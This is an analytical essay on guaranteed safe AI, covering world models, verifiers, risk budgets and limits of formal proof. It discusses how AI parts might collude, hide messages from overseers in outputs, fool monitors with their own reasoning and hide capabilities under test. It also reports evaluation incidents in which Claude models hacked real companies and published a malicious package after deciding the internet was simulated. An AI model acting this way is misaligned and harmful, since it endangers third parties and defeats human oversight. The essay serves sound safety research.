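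Errors that let a proof succeed are much harder to notice. Suppose the model of the air filters leaves out a toxic gas that they release when they overheat. The planner may produce a policy that runs them very hot, and the proof that this harms nobody will be correct relative to the model. The modellers that look for surprising events will not find the gas, because they search only what the model allows. Laboratory tests or a reviewer who knows about filters might reveal it. Davidad accepts that an AI could exploit holes in current science, but his intuition is that there aren't many. The elicitors have a similar weakness, since they help only when people recognise a bad outcome on seeing it.

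Trying the plan would be expensive even if it failed. Kolly and Segerie think the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and that writing the world model would require AI close to human-level generality. They therefore proposed testing parts of the plan early, for example in a toy version of the video game Super Mario. The commenter who doubted the robot factory expected small prototypes to fail and saw that as a reason to build them sooner.

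### Two strawberries and nothing else

A well-known problem in AI alignment shows how much such a proof would have to cover. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, but not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Nate Soares of MIRI discusses the problem in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes a very capable system. If the system then stops, its makers have shown they can control how it uses that capability.

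In the comments under davidad's post, a reader used this problem to retell part of the plan. People first build a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They cannot be sure that it is right, so they treat it as a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models that they hope contains something close to reality. They then need a policy $\pi$ and a proof that

$$P_M(\text{two matching strawberries and no other high-level effect} \mid \pi) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

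The words "for every" are essential because a harmful policy can look safe on average. Suppose a policy secretly plants a harmful device in the laboratory, and only one model in a hundred includes the mechanism that makes the device work. Averaged over all the models, the policy could look about 99% safe. But it almost certainly fails in the one model with the mechanism, which is enough to reject it. The plan depends on $\mathcal{M}$ containing, for every harmful policy, at least one model in which the harm is visible.

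But $\mathcal{M}$ cannot include every possible model. Physics allows all the air in a room to rush into one corner, with a tiny probability. If one of the models made that likely, no policy would pass. The set has to include enough models to expose tricks while still letting some useful policy pass. People also need a definition of "no other high-level effect" that lets the machine warm the room but not take over the building next door.

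Nobody has to trust the system that searches for the policy and the proof. The policy may be a highly capable general AI, but it comes with a proof that it will make the strawberries and shut down. The reader, who was explaining this idea without defending it, saw two obvious difficulties. Finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI, and any system able to find it will also be good at finding flaws in the theorem's assumptions. The reader thought that if the method works, it should also work on a much smaller example. Davidad reportedly agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

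### Is the whole problem inside one part?

Soares objected to Drexler's services in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), a few months before davidad published his draft. He expected that if AI were split into services, either the parts would lack the heart of intelligence and be unable to do enough to matter, or one part would have so much of it that the whole alignment problem would be inside that part. In the filter example, ordinary software could probably schedule the installations. But if the governments wanted a defence against a virus that nobody had seen before, some part of the system would have to invent one.

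Davidad accepts that one part of his design, the planner, will be very intelligent. Formal specifications and model-checking direct it at the right objective. It learns only from the world model, which limits what it can find out about the people checking its work. He concedes that his plan avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He regards the plan as a compromise, because powerful AI may arrive before anyone has solved that problem.

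A commenter replied that the central problem is more immediate. For an impressive task, people need a system that gains understanding they don't have, and they need to survive while it does so. The commenter suspected that the system would gain this understanding during modelling, and warned that such proposals risk becoming a shell game in which the source of the large effects is always in some other part. Davidad answered that modelling would mostly consolidate known science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which the planner does and which is therefore subject to the check.

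This is a good answer to Soares about the planner's motives. If the check is sound and the planner can affect the world only through approved policies, nobody needs to know its goals. But the planner also uses all its ability to find policies that pass, and exploiting an error in the world model or the features may be the easiest way to pass. The safety of the design therefore depends mainly on the world model and the features, which people can at least read and correct.

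Soares also expected that developers of undivided systems would build transformative AI first, and that their systems would end the world before people with divided ones could save it. No architecture can prevent that by itself. Davidad was relying on a coalition of companies and governments, and his roadmap called for an international consortium by 2029. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now considers timely international agreement on such a workflow less likely.

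### Can the parts collude?

If one AI checks another, the two might cooperate against the people who rely on them. The usual argument is that systems far more capable than their overseers would see that they all gain by cooperating, and could predict one another well enough to do so without communicating. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) repeats the reply Drexler published in 2019, that collusion depends on conditions designers can control.

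Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Designers can make it harder by using many systems with different training and opposed objectives, and by restricting the channels between them. They can use fixed models that keep no memory from one problem to the next, so that no system can reward another for past help. They can also leave information about the wider situation out of the training data. Above all, they can arrange the work so that a deception fails if even one participant exposes it.

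Suppose ten critics review a deceptive plan, and each would expose it with probability 0.3. If the critics are independent, the chance that they all fail to expose it is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If they are ten copies of one model, they may all behave the same way, and the chance could be as high as 70%. Drexler says engineers have practical reasons to prefer variety anyway, because competing proposals and critics produce better answers. That may be true, but running one good model in every role is simpler, and a developer in a hurry may well do that.

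Davidad finds Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed ensembles, but he does not extend it to small, unconstrained arrangements such as debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other before a human judge. For debate, he agrees with Yudkowsky that the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the systems become superintelligent. His own design gives some of the AIs very little to collude with, such as those that only suggest where the checker should look next.

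The modellers have much more influence. If developers built the modellers and the planner from the same underlying AI, a modeller could leave out of the world model the process that the planner later exploits, and the proof would still succeed. Drexler's conditions therefore matter most among the AIs that help write the world model and the specification, because the proof assumes their work is correct.

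## The safety argument and the requirements it sets

A proof that takes the world model and the specification as given is only one part of a safety argument. The definition of guaranteed safe AI, the family of approaches that includes the open agency architecture, shows what the proof contributes and what the other parts of the argument must supply.

### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification.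 If feasible, it should be a *sound overapproximation*, which includes everything that can happen and may also include things that can't.

In the formal version, the world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next, so its builders can leave open what they don't know. The specification $\psi$ gives each policy $\pi$ a value between 0 and 1 under that model, and the verifier $V_\psi$ calculates a range for this value. The system qualifies if the range lies within a permissible set $A$:

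$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq A.$$

Suppose an AI runs a city's waterworks, and $\psi$ is the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, that the water stays safe for a week. If the city requires at least 0.9999, then $A$ is the interval from 0.9999 to 1. A policy passes if the verifier bounds its $\psi$ between 0.99995 and 1. It fails if the verifier can only bound $\psi$ between 0.99 and 1, even though the true value may be high enough.

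The definition does not depend on how developers trained the AI or whether anybody understands its internal workings.

### Eight requirements

The guarantee is about a model, and eight requirements must be met for it to apply to the real water that the city's residents drink. Three come from the definition, and Dalrymple and colleagues raise four more elsewhere in their paper. The eighth, about hidden influence, comes from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors. The list below gives an example for each requirement of what happens at the waterworks without it.

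1. Every consequential output passes the gate. Otherwise the AI might change a chemical dose through a forgotten maintenance connection.
2. The world model covers all relevant effects. If it omits the fact that acidic water dissolves lead from old pipes, the gate can approve settings that poison people.
3. The specification rules out the harms that matter, and a system can fully satisfy it. A specification that limits bacteria but forgets lead allows the same poisoning, even with a perfect model of the pipes.
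4. The verifier is correct. A bug could make it accept a faulty proof.
5. Released outputs carry no hidden influence. The AI could hide a message to another AI in the last digits of harmless doses.
6. A safe fallback exists. The city still needs water if the gate rejects every proposal.
7. The running system is the one the verifier examined. A proof about last month's control software does not cover this month's update.
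8. Nobody runs a comparable system outside the scheme. An AI without a gate could attack the waterworks from elsewhere.

If all eight requirements hold, the chance that such AI causes serious harm is no higher than the verifier's bound. If any one fails, harm can follow even if the others hold. Hidden influence is a partial exception, because a complete world model would include the effect of a hidden message on whoever receives it. But such a model might have to include human psychology, so Ammann deals with hidden influence separately.

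The specification has to be fully satisfiable because a strong optimiser will otherwise keep optimising. For example, an AI told to deliver as little lead as possible through a water supply always has a reason to reduce the lead further, perhaps by cutting off the supply. If the specification instead sets a fixed limit on lead, the AI gains nothing from further reductions once the water meets that limit.

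Ammann's remedy for hidden influence is to restrict the AI's choice of answers. If $k$ answers are acceptable and the AI can also decline to answer, its choice can convey at most

$$\log_2(k+1) \text{ bits.}$$

An AI that can give any of 1,023 acceptable answers, or none, can convey up to 10 bits of information each time through its choice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one, which reduces the limit to one bit because the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. Designers could also settle for a cap on the information in the choice. A commenter pointed out that the AI might still send signals through its response times or energy use. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that anyone could prove unique. That fraction may be small, since tasks such as scheduling a city's pumps usually have many good answers.

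The fallback needs as much care as the AI, because switching a system off can be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. Ammann describes keeping a simpler, more conservative controller on standby. Before the AI takes its next steps, the gate checks that this controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the gate hands control to it instead of letting the AI proceed. Matching the proof to the running machine is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system, but people then have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

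### A risk budget

Nobody can be certain that any of these requirements holds. Let $F_i$ be the event that requirement $i$ fails badly enough to allow serious harm, and let $b$ be the verifier's bound on the chance of harm when they all hold. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le b + \sum_{i=1}^{8} P(F_i).$$

The sum counts overlapping failures more than once, which can only make the bound too high, so the bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), adds up doubts by the same rule and calls it sound but often highly conservative.

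The figures in this table are invented to show how the budget works.

| Requirement | Illustrative chance of serious failure in a year |
|---|---|
| Every output passes the gate | 1% |
| The world model covers all relevant effects | 5% |
| The specification rules out the harms that matter | 3% |
| The verifier is correct | 0.01% |
| No hidden influence | 0.5% |
| A safe fallback exists | 0.5% |
| The running system is the verified one | 0.5% |
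| No comparable system outside the scheme | 10% |
| Sum | 20.51% |

Even if the certified chance of harm is one in a million, the bound on the total risk is about 20.5%. Perfecting the verifier would lower that bound by 0.01 percentage points, while halving the 10% chance of a dangerous system outside the scheme would lower it by five points. As long as that chance stays at 10%, the probability that at least one requirement fails cannot be below 10%, however likely the other seven are to hold.

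Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this kind of calculation to a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. With eight requirements, the figure would be about 99.4%. For the eight failure chances to add up to one in a million, they would have to average one in eight million. Barrett and colleagues suspect that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future. Predicting whether anyone will run a dangerous system outside the scheme is such a judgement.

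They add that the numbers could improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. Safeguards can similarly support one another. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to the fallback if there are signs that the world model is wrong. If a monitor caught nine in ten serious errors in time, the world model's 5% would fall to 0.5% and the sum to about 16%. Such monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. A critic who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted replied to Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The critic is right that the word "guaranteed" suggests more certainty than a world model that may be wrong can provide.

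The length of deployment matters as well. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in ten thousand, this is about 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Repeating the check helps only if people also use the interval to improve the model, because a hundred periods of 100 steps at the same error rate also give 37%.

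### When an AI can go around the gate

The requirement that every output pass the gate may be harder to meet than it looks, even though it concerns ordinary software and network connections. Anthropic had trouble with a simpler version, keeping its models off the internet during security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three failures on 30 July, and the company reported a fourth on 9 September.

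All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model's task was to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into its systems in four runs. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems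 after it could not abort its task.

In the behavior Anthropic considers most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

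In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

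Telling the models that there was no internet access did not restrict them, and it even gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. A limit that exists only in a prompt works only if the model understands it as intended and complies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment, and to check the isolation before every evaluation. Clearer wording would probably help, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. But a model can still ignore an instruction, so the isolation has to work even when it does.

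Using a second AI to monitor the first may not be enough either. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that its environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor would have flagged about 50%. Designers should therefore be wary of letting a gate rely on the AI's own account of why an action is harmless.

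None of these exercises had a formally verified gate, so the incidents are not evidence for or against such gates. Anthropic believes that ordinary isolation would have prevented all four if it had been set up as intended. But the incidents illustrate an assumption on which any proof about a gate depends. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the software through which an agent acts can enforce a policy whatever action the AI requests. The guarantee holds regardless of the AI's abilities or intentions, but it requires *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified software. An open connection that bypasses the software would break this assumption without making the proof invalid. People also have to trust the policy, the proof-checking tools and the match between modelled and real events.

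The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A proof covering the flawed component might have prevented this. Finding a connection left open by mistake requires someone to compare the actual installation with the design. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was intended, isolation would not have been the solution. A gate would have needed a specification to distinguish the unauthorised actions from permitted ones, as well as a barrier to block them.

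### How capable a system the argument covers

Ammann proposes guaranteed safe AI for systems more capable than those that could significantly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone. Systems in this range might manipulate the people who talk to them, copy themselves out of a laboratory, or carry out AI research and improve themselves. Ammann expects current safety methods to be inadequate for these systems, but thinks people could still contain them and get useful work from them.

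The best current models may already be entering this range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research and development. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

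The upper limit makes sense because experts build the world model from known science. A system that discovered an unknown physical effect could use it in a plan that passed every check, and no reviewer would know what the model was missing. The system might also use the effect to send signals around the gate. Ammann therefore presents the approach as containment, and does not claim that it would give such a system goals people could trust without containment.

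The approach is also limited to subjects that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Ammann considers power grids and supply chains suitable, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. The workshop critic complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to defend the approach's feasibility, but cite the need for guarantees on advanced AI in general to argue for its importance. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing infrastructure would limit the damage from AI outside the scheme. This is a reasonable case for building such systems, but the guarantee would still not cover AI outside the scheme.

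Developers would also need to know when a system was approaching the upper limit. They would probably have to test for this, and a system that recognised the test could hide its capabilities.

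## The world model and its errors

A verifier can examine a waterworks controller alone and prove that it never sets the chlorine dose above a fixed limit. It would need more than the controller to prove that nobody falls ill, because illness also depends on the reservoir, the pipes and the people who drink the water. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Checking how outcomes relate to inputs requires a world model, which describes how the outputs affect the world outside the system.

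The world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. A model of the waterworks can ignore the colour of the taps, but it has to include quantities that nobody measures directly, such as the lead in a child's blood.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. Several of these involve causal models, which describe what would change if somebody intervened.

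| Level | What the developers have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model, only assumptions buried in the training data | A chatbot that its developer trains and then red-teams |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts what a web page will show after a click |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models they wrote themselves | A system that learns about epidemics and gives reasonable weight to the published models of measles |
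| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | An epidemic simulator that an AI drafted and epidemiologists checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A model of water flow that provably allows everything the underlying molecules can do |
| 5 | No model, because the proof covers every possible world | A proof that a mail program never sends an unsigned message, whatever arrives from outside |

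Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, have no world model, because nobody has written down the assumptions at Level 0 and the proof at Level 5 needs none. Level 5 is the strongest level but also the narrowest, since the proof about the mail program doesn't show whether the signed messages do any harm.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues place this work at Level 4 or 5. They doubt that anyone could write a model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand, so an AI would have to write it as a program or learn it from data, for example by Bayesian inference. Level 4 also requires a lot of computation, which its advocates hope to reduce by building models in layers, as science describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Physics is incomplete, so the specification would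 also have to keep the system within conditions where current theories are accurate.

A system can model some things more rigorously than others, for example its sensors more rigorously than the people around it. A guarantee about those people is then only as reliable as the system's model of them.

### Known chances and unknown ones

Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but the chance of a six is known to be one in six. A new type of pump with no service record also has some chance of failing this year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Economists call not knowing the probability Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. A modeller who simply gave the pump a 5% chance of failure would be treating a guess as knowledge.

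The alternative is to write down every probability that the evidence leaves open. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, and the modeller assumes that the true distribution is in the set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also requires the set to be convex, so that any blend of two members is also a member, and closed, so that it includes its boundary. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Isaac Levi and Peter Walley with much of the groundwork, and describes how these methods evaluate a choice by its lowest expected value across the set.

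*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) has an example that is small enough to work by hand. A robot moves along three points in a row, and each attempt to advance succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose that the first point is in front of a fire exit, that the robot gets two attempts to move on, and that it stays put whenever an attempt fails. The specification allows at most a 0.2 chance that it is still blocking the exit afterwards. If the attempts succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

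$$P(\text{still blocking}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) \le 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

The product shrinks as either probability rises, so the worst case is when both are 0.6. Mixing two distributions gives a weighted average of their chances of a blocked exit, so no mixture can be worse than the worse of the two. One calculation therefore covers infinitely many distributions, and the robot passes even though nobody knows its true success rate.

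A modeller who used the midpoint, 0.75, would have calculated a chance of about 0.06. That would appear to prove a stricter limit of 0.1, but a robot with a true success rate of 0.6 would break that limit. With the credal set, the stricter proof fails, as it should. Testing can reduce the uncertainty enough for the proof to succeed. If tests showed that the success rate was at least 0.7, the worst case would fall to 0.09, which is within the limit.

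Work on modelling languages that handle both chance and open possibilities is fairly new. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) records that researchers had good mathematical structures for each kind of uncertainty separately, but had found one that combines them only in the preceding months. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann still describes a language that handles both as an aim.

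### Leaving people's behaviour open

Many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead, where the modeller lists what a person might do, without attaching probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every item on the list.

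Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is standing a distance $d$ from its lane and can move at a speed of at most $w$. The car can slow down by $a$ metres per second every second. If the rule is that it must be able to stop before the pedestrian could reach the lane, and its reaction time is negligible, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{v}{a} \le \frac{d}{w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le \frac{a\,d}{w}.$$

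With $a = 8$, a pedestrian two metres away and a walking speed of at most 2 metres per second, the car can drive at 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h, without anyone having to predict whether the pedestrian will step out. But people can run. If the model allows for 8 metres per second, the limit falls to about 7 km/h, and the car has to drive that slowly past everyone on the pavement, although nearly all of them will stay there. Allowing for more possible human behaviour makes the proof more reliable but the car less useful.

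The total of many individual actions is sometimes easier to predict than any one of them. A grid operator cannot tell whether one household will switch on a kettle in the next minute. But if a million households each do so independently with a probability of 1%, the total will almost certainly be within 500 of 10,000. This estimate can fail when the households do not act independently, such as when many switch on their kettles at half-time in a cup final. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual actions that do not average out in this way.

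The model can leave the pedestrian's behaviour unspecified because people can only move so fast. No comparable limit applies to what someone might do after reading a persuasive message. If the model allows the reader to do anything, some of the allowed actions will be terrible, and the verifier will have to reject every message, even a harmless one such as a weather forecast.

### How errors add up

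A proof holds in the real world as long as the model is accurate, so the guarantee weakens with every step. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a proven policy stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is about 90% at 1,000 steps and 37% at 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. To guarantee a 99% probability of staying safe for a year, its model could go wrong at most about once in three billion steps.

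The bound is pessimistic because many errors in a model are harmless, but it may also be too optimistic because it assumes that the error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ however many steps have already succeeded. If the modeller knows only that each step, taken by itself, has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the errors could be spread out so that no run contains more than one. The guarantee is then $1 - n\varepsilon$, which is 90% at 1,000 steps and zero at 10,000.

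A model's errors can also be present from the start. For example, a model of the waterworks either includes the corrosion of old pipes or leaves it out. If there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something fatal, confidence starts at 95% and need not fall much as the run gets longer.

It is also unclear where a trustworthy value of $\varepsilon$ would come from. Testers who sample ordinary operation would need about 30,000 steps without a discrepancy to be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0001. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that people can analyse formally, and cites research in which such models came with a measurable error. Either way, the figure applies only to the situations in which it was measured. A strong planner tends to find the plans that the model is wrong about, so the error rate on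 the plans it chooses could be far higher than on a random sample.

### Does a proof about a model say anything about the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has ever proved anything about a physical machine. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. The guarantee did not cover the descent, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

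Dickson also objects that a physical model needs data about the starting state, and that nobody can collect enough of it. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about a million times as much. Dickson also writes that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the entire body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says similar proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

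Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that every model is imperfect, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model includes only temperatures below 50 degrees for a machine, and the temperature does stay below 50, a proof that relies on this limit holds whatever the exact temperature is. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. It also requires less data, because a range of possible starting states can replace a precise measurement.

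Ammann applies this to Dickson's virus. One could check every protein that the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in, even though predicting how often a patient will cough is hopeless. Each check involves only a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

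This answers Dickson on precision. But the answer is safe only if biologists know every route by which a virus enters a cell and the chemistry of each pair can be calculated. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could use CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA, so the sequence would not need to enter a cell by itself. A model is a sound overapproximation only if it leaves nothing out, which no proof inside the model can establish.

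The reply about starting states depends on whether measurement errors shrink or grow as the system runs. If a one-millimetre error halves with every step, it soon stops mattering, roughly as a thermostat brings a room to the same temperature whether it started warm or cold. If the error doubles with every step, the range of possibilities is more than a kilometre wide after 20 steps. The overapproximation is still sound, but it includes so many possibilities that hardly any policy could pass. The argument therefore needs Ammann's own restriction to domains without dominant chaotic dynamics.

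Dalrymple and colleagues have a bolder reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that in that case the world must be predictable enough for people to build adequate models too. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the model has to cover every plan the attacker might try. They argue more convincingly that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that stating them in a world model at least lets others dispute them.

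### Watching for a wrong model

Ammann's further defence is a *runtime monitor*, which compares sensor readings with what the model allows. If the model rules out temperatures above 50 degrees and a sensor reads 53, either the model or the sensor is wrong, and control passes to a backup. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and Ammann gives this as an example of a model that could use a monitor. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has proved a limit on how much the springs' behaviour can differ from that of real rubber, but a monitor could detect when the ball starts to move differently from the model's predictions.

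A single reading can refute a hard limit like the 50 degrees, but probabilities are harder to check. If the robot at the fire exit has a worn wheel and succeeds only half the time, its true probability of blocking the exit is 0.25, which is over the limit. But a robot with a success rate of 0.6 also fails often, so a monitor that tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 150 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion and the truth is one in a thousand, the first evidence of the error may be the catastrophe itself.

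A monitor also detects only what its sensors measure. A perfect record of temperatures and flow rates would not reveal lead in the water. Monitoring works best for equipment such as pumps and power lines, where engineers know how it fails and have instruments that detect problems early enough to act. It helps much less when the harm is sudden or comes through something nobody thought to include in the model.

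### When an AI writes the model

Writing such models by hand is slow, so their advocates count on AI to draft them and experts to check them. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested the drafting in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, written descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each. Each language model tried each game three times, for a total of 135 drafts.

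Of the 135 drafts, 134 passed a mechanical check that, among other things, they ran and their probabilities added up. Only 28 had the same structure as the model the researchers had written. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the rules excluded, and its draft grew to 101 states. All 135 drafts passed an automatic checklist of required content, so the checklist would not have caught these problems.

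Some of the mismatches are probably harmless. The comparison penalises a draft for splitting one state into two, and when all five language models diverge on the same game, the game's description may allow several reasonable readings. The researchers switched off the language models' reasoning for the games and did not measure whether the differences led to worse plans. For safety, whether a draft includes too much or too little matters more than how many errors it contains. On the games, the drafts mostly included too much, which may be tolerable in an overapproximation. On more open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left out things that the researchers expected. Omissions are the dangerous kind of error, because a verifier cannot consider a consequence that is missing from the model.

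Verifying the model's code does not fix this. According to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a program that exactly reproduces the declared rules of a world adds no error of its own when an agent plans with it, so all the remaining error comes from the declared rules and from how the system perceives its surroundings. The experts' audit at Level 3 is meant to find such mistakes, but Djaffal and colleagues had not yet run their planned human review.

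### Learned predictors as guardrails

Developers who want protection now can skip the formal model and ask a language model what an action would lead to. This is a Level 1 world model, near the weak end of the scale, because nobody can audit it and its predictions have no error bound. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that even accurate predictions do not make such a system safe, since mistakes can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan.

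Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of protection in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four language models as agents in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit covers office-style computer work with rules about access and privacy, and IS-Bench covers household tasks. Each agent worked under three arrangements: without predictions, with a predictor it had the option to consult, and with a gate that blocked any action the predictor rated too risky and prompted the agent to revise it. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

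The table shows each score without predictions and then with the gate. Safety adherence and completion are scores out of 100 for the computer work. Safe success is the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Computer work: safety adherence | Computer work: completion | Household: safe success | Household: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
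| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 | 96.2 → 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 | 98.7 → 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 | 97.5 → 94.0 |

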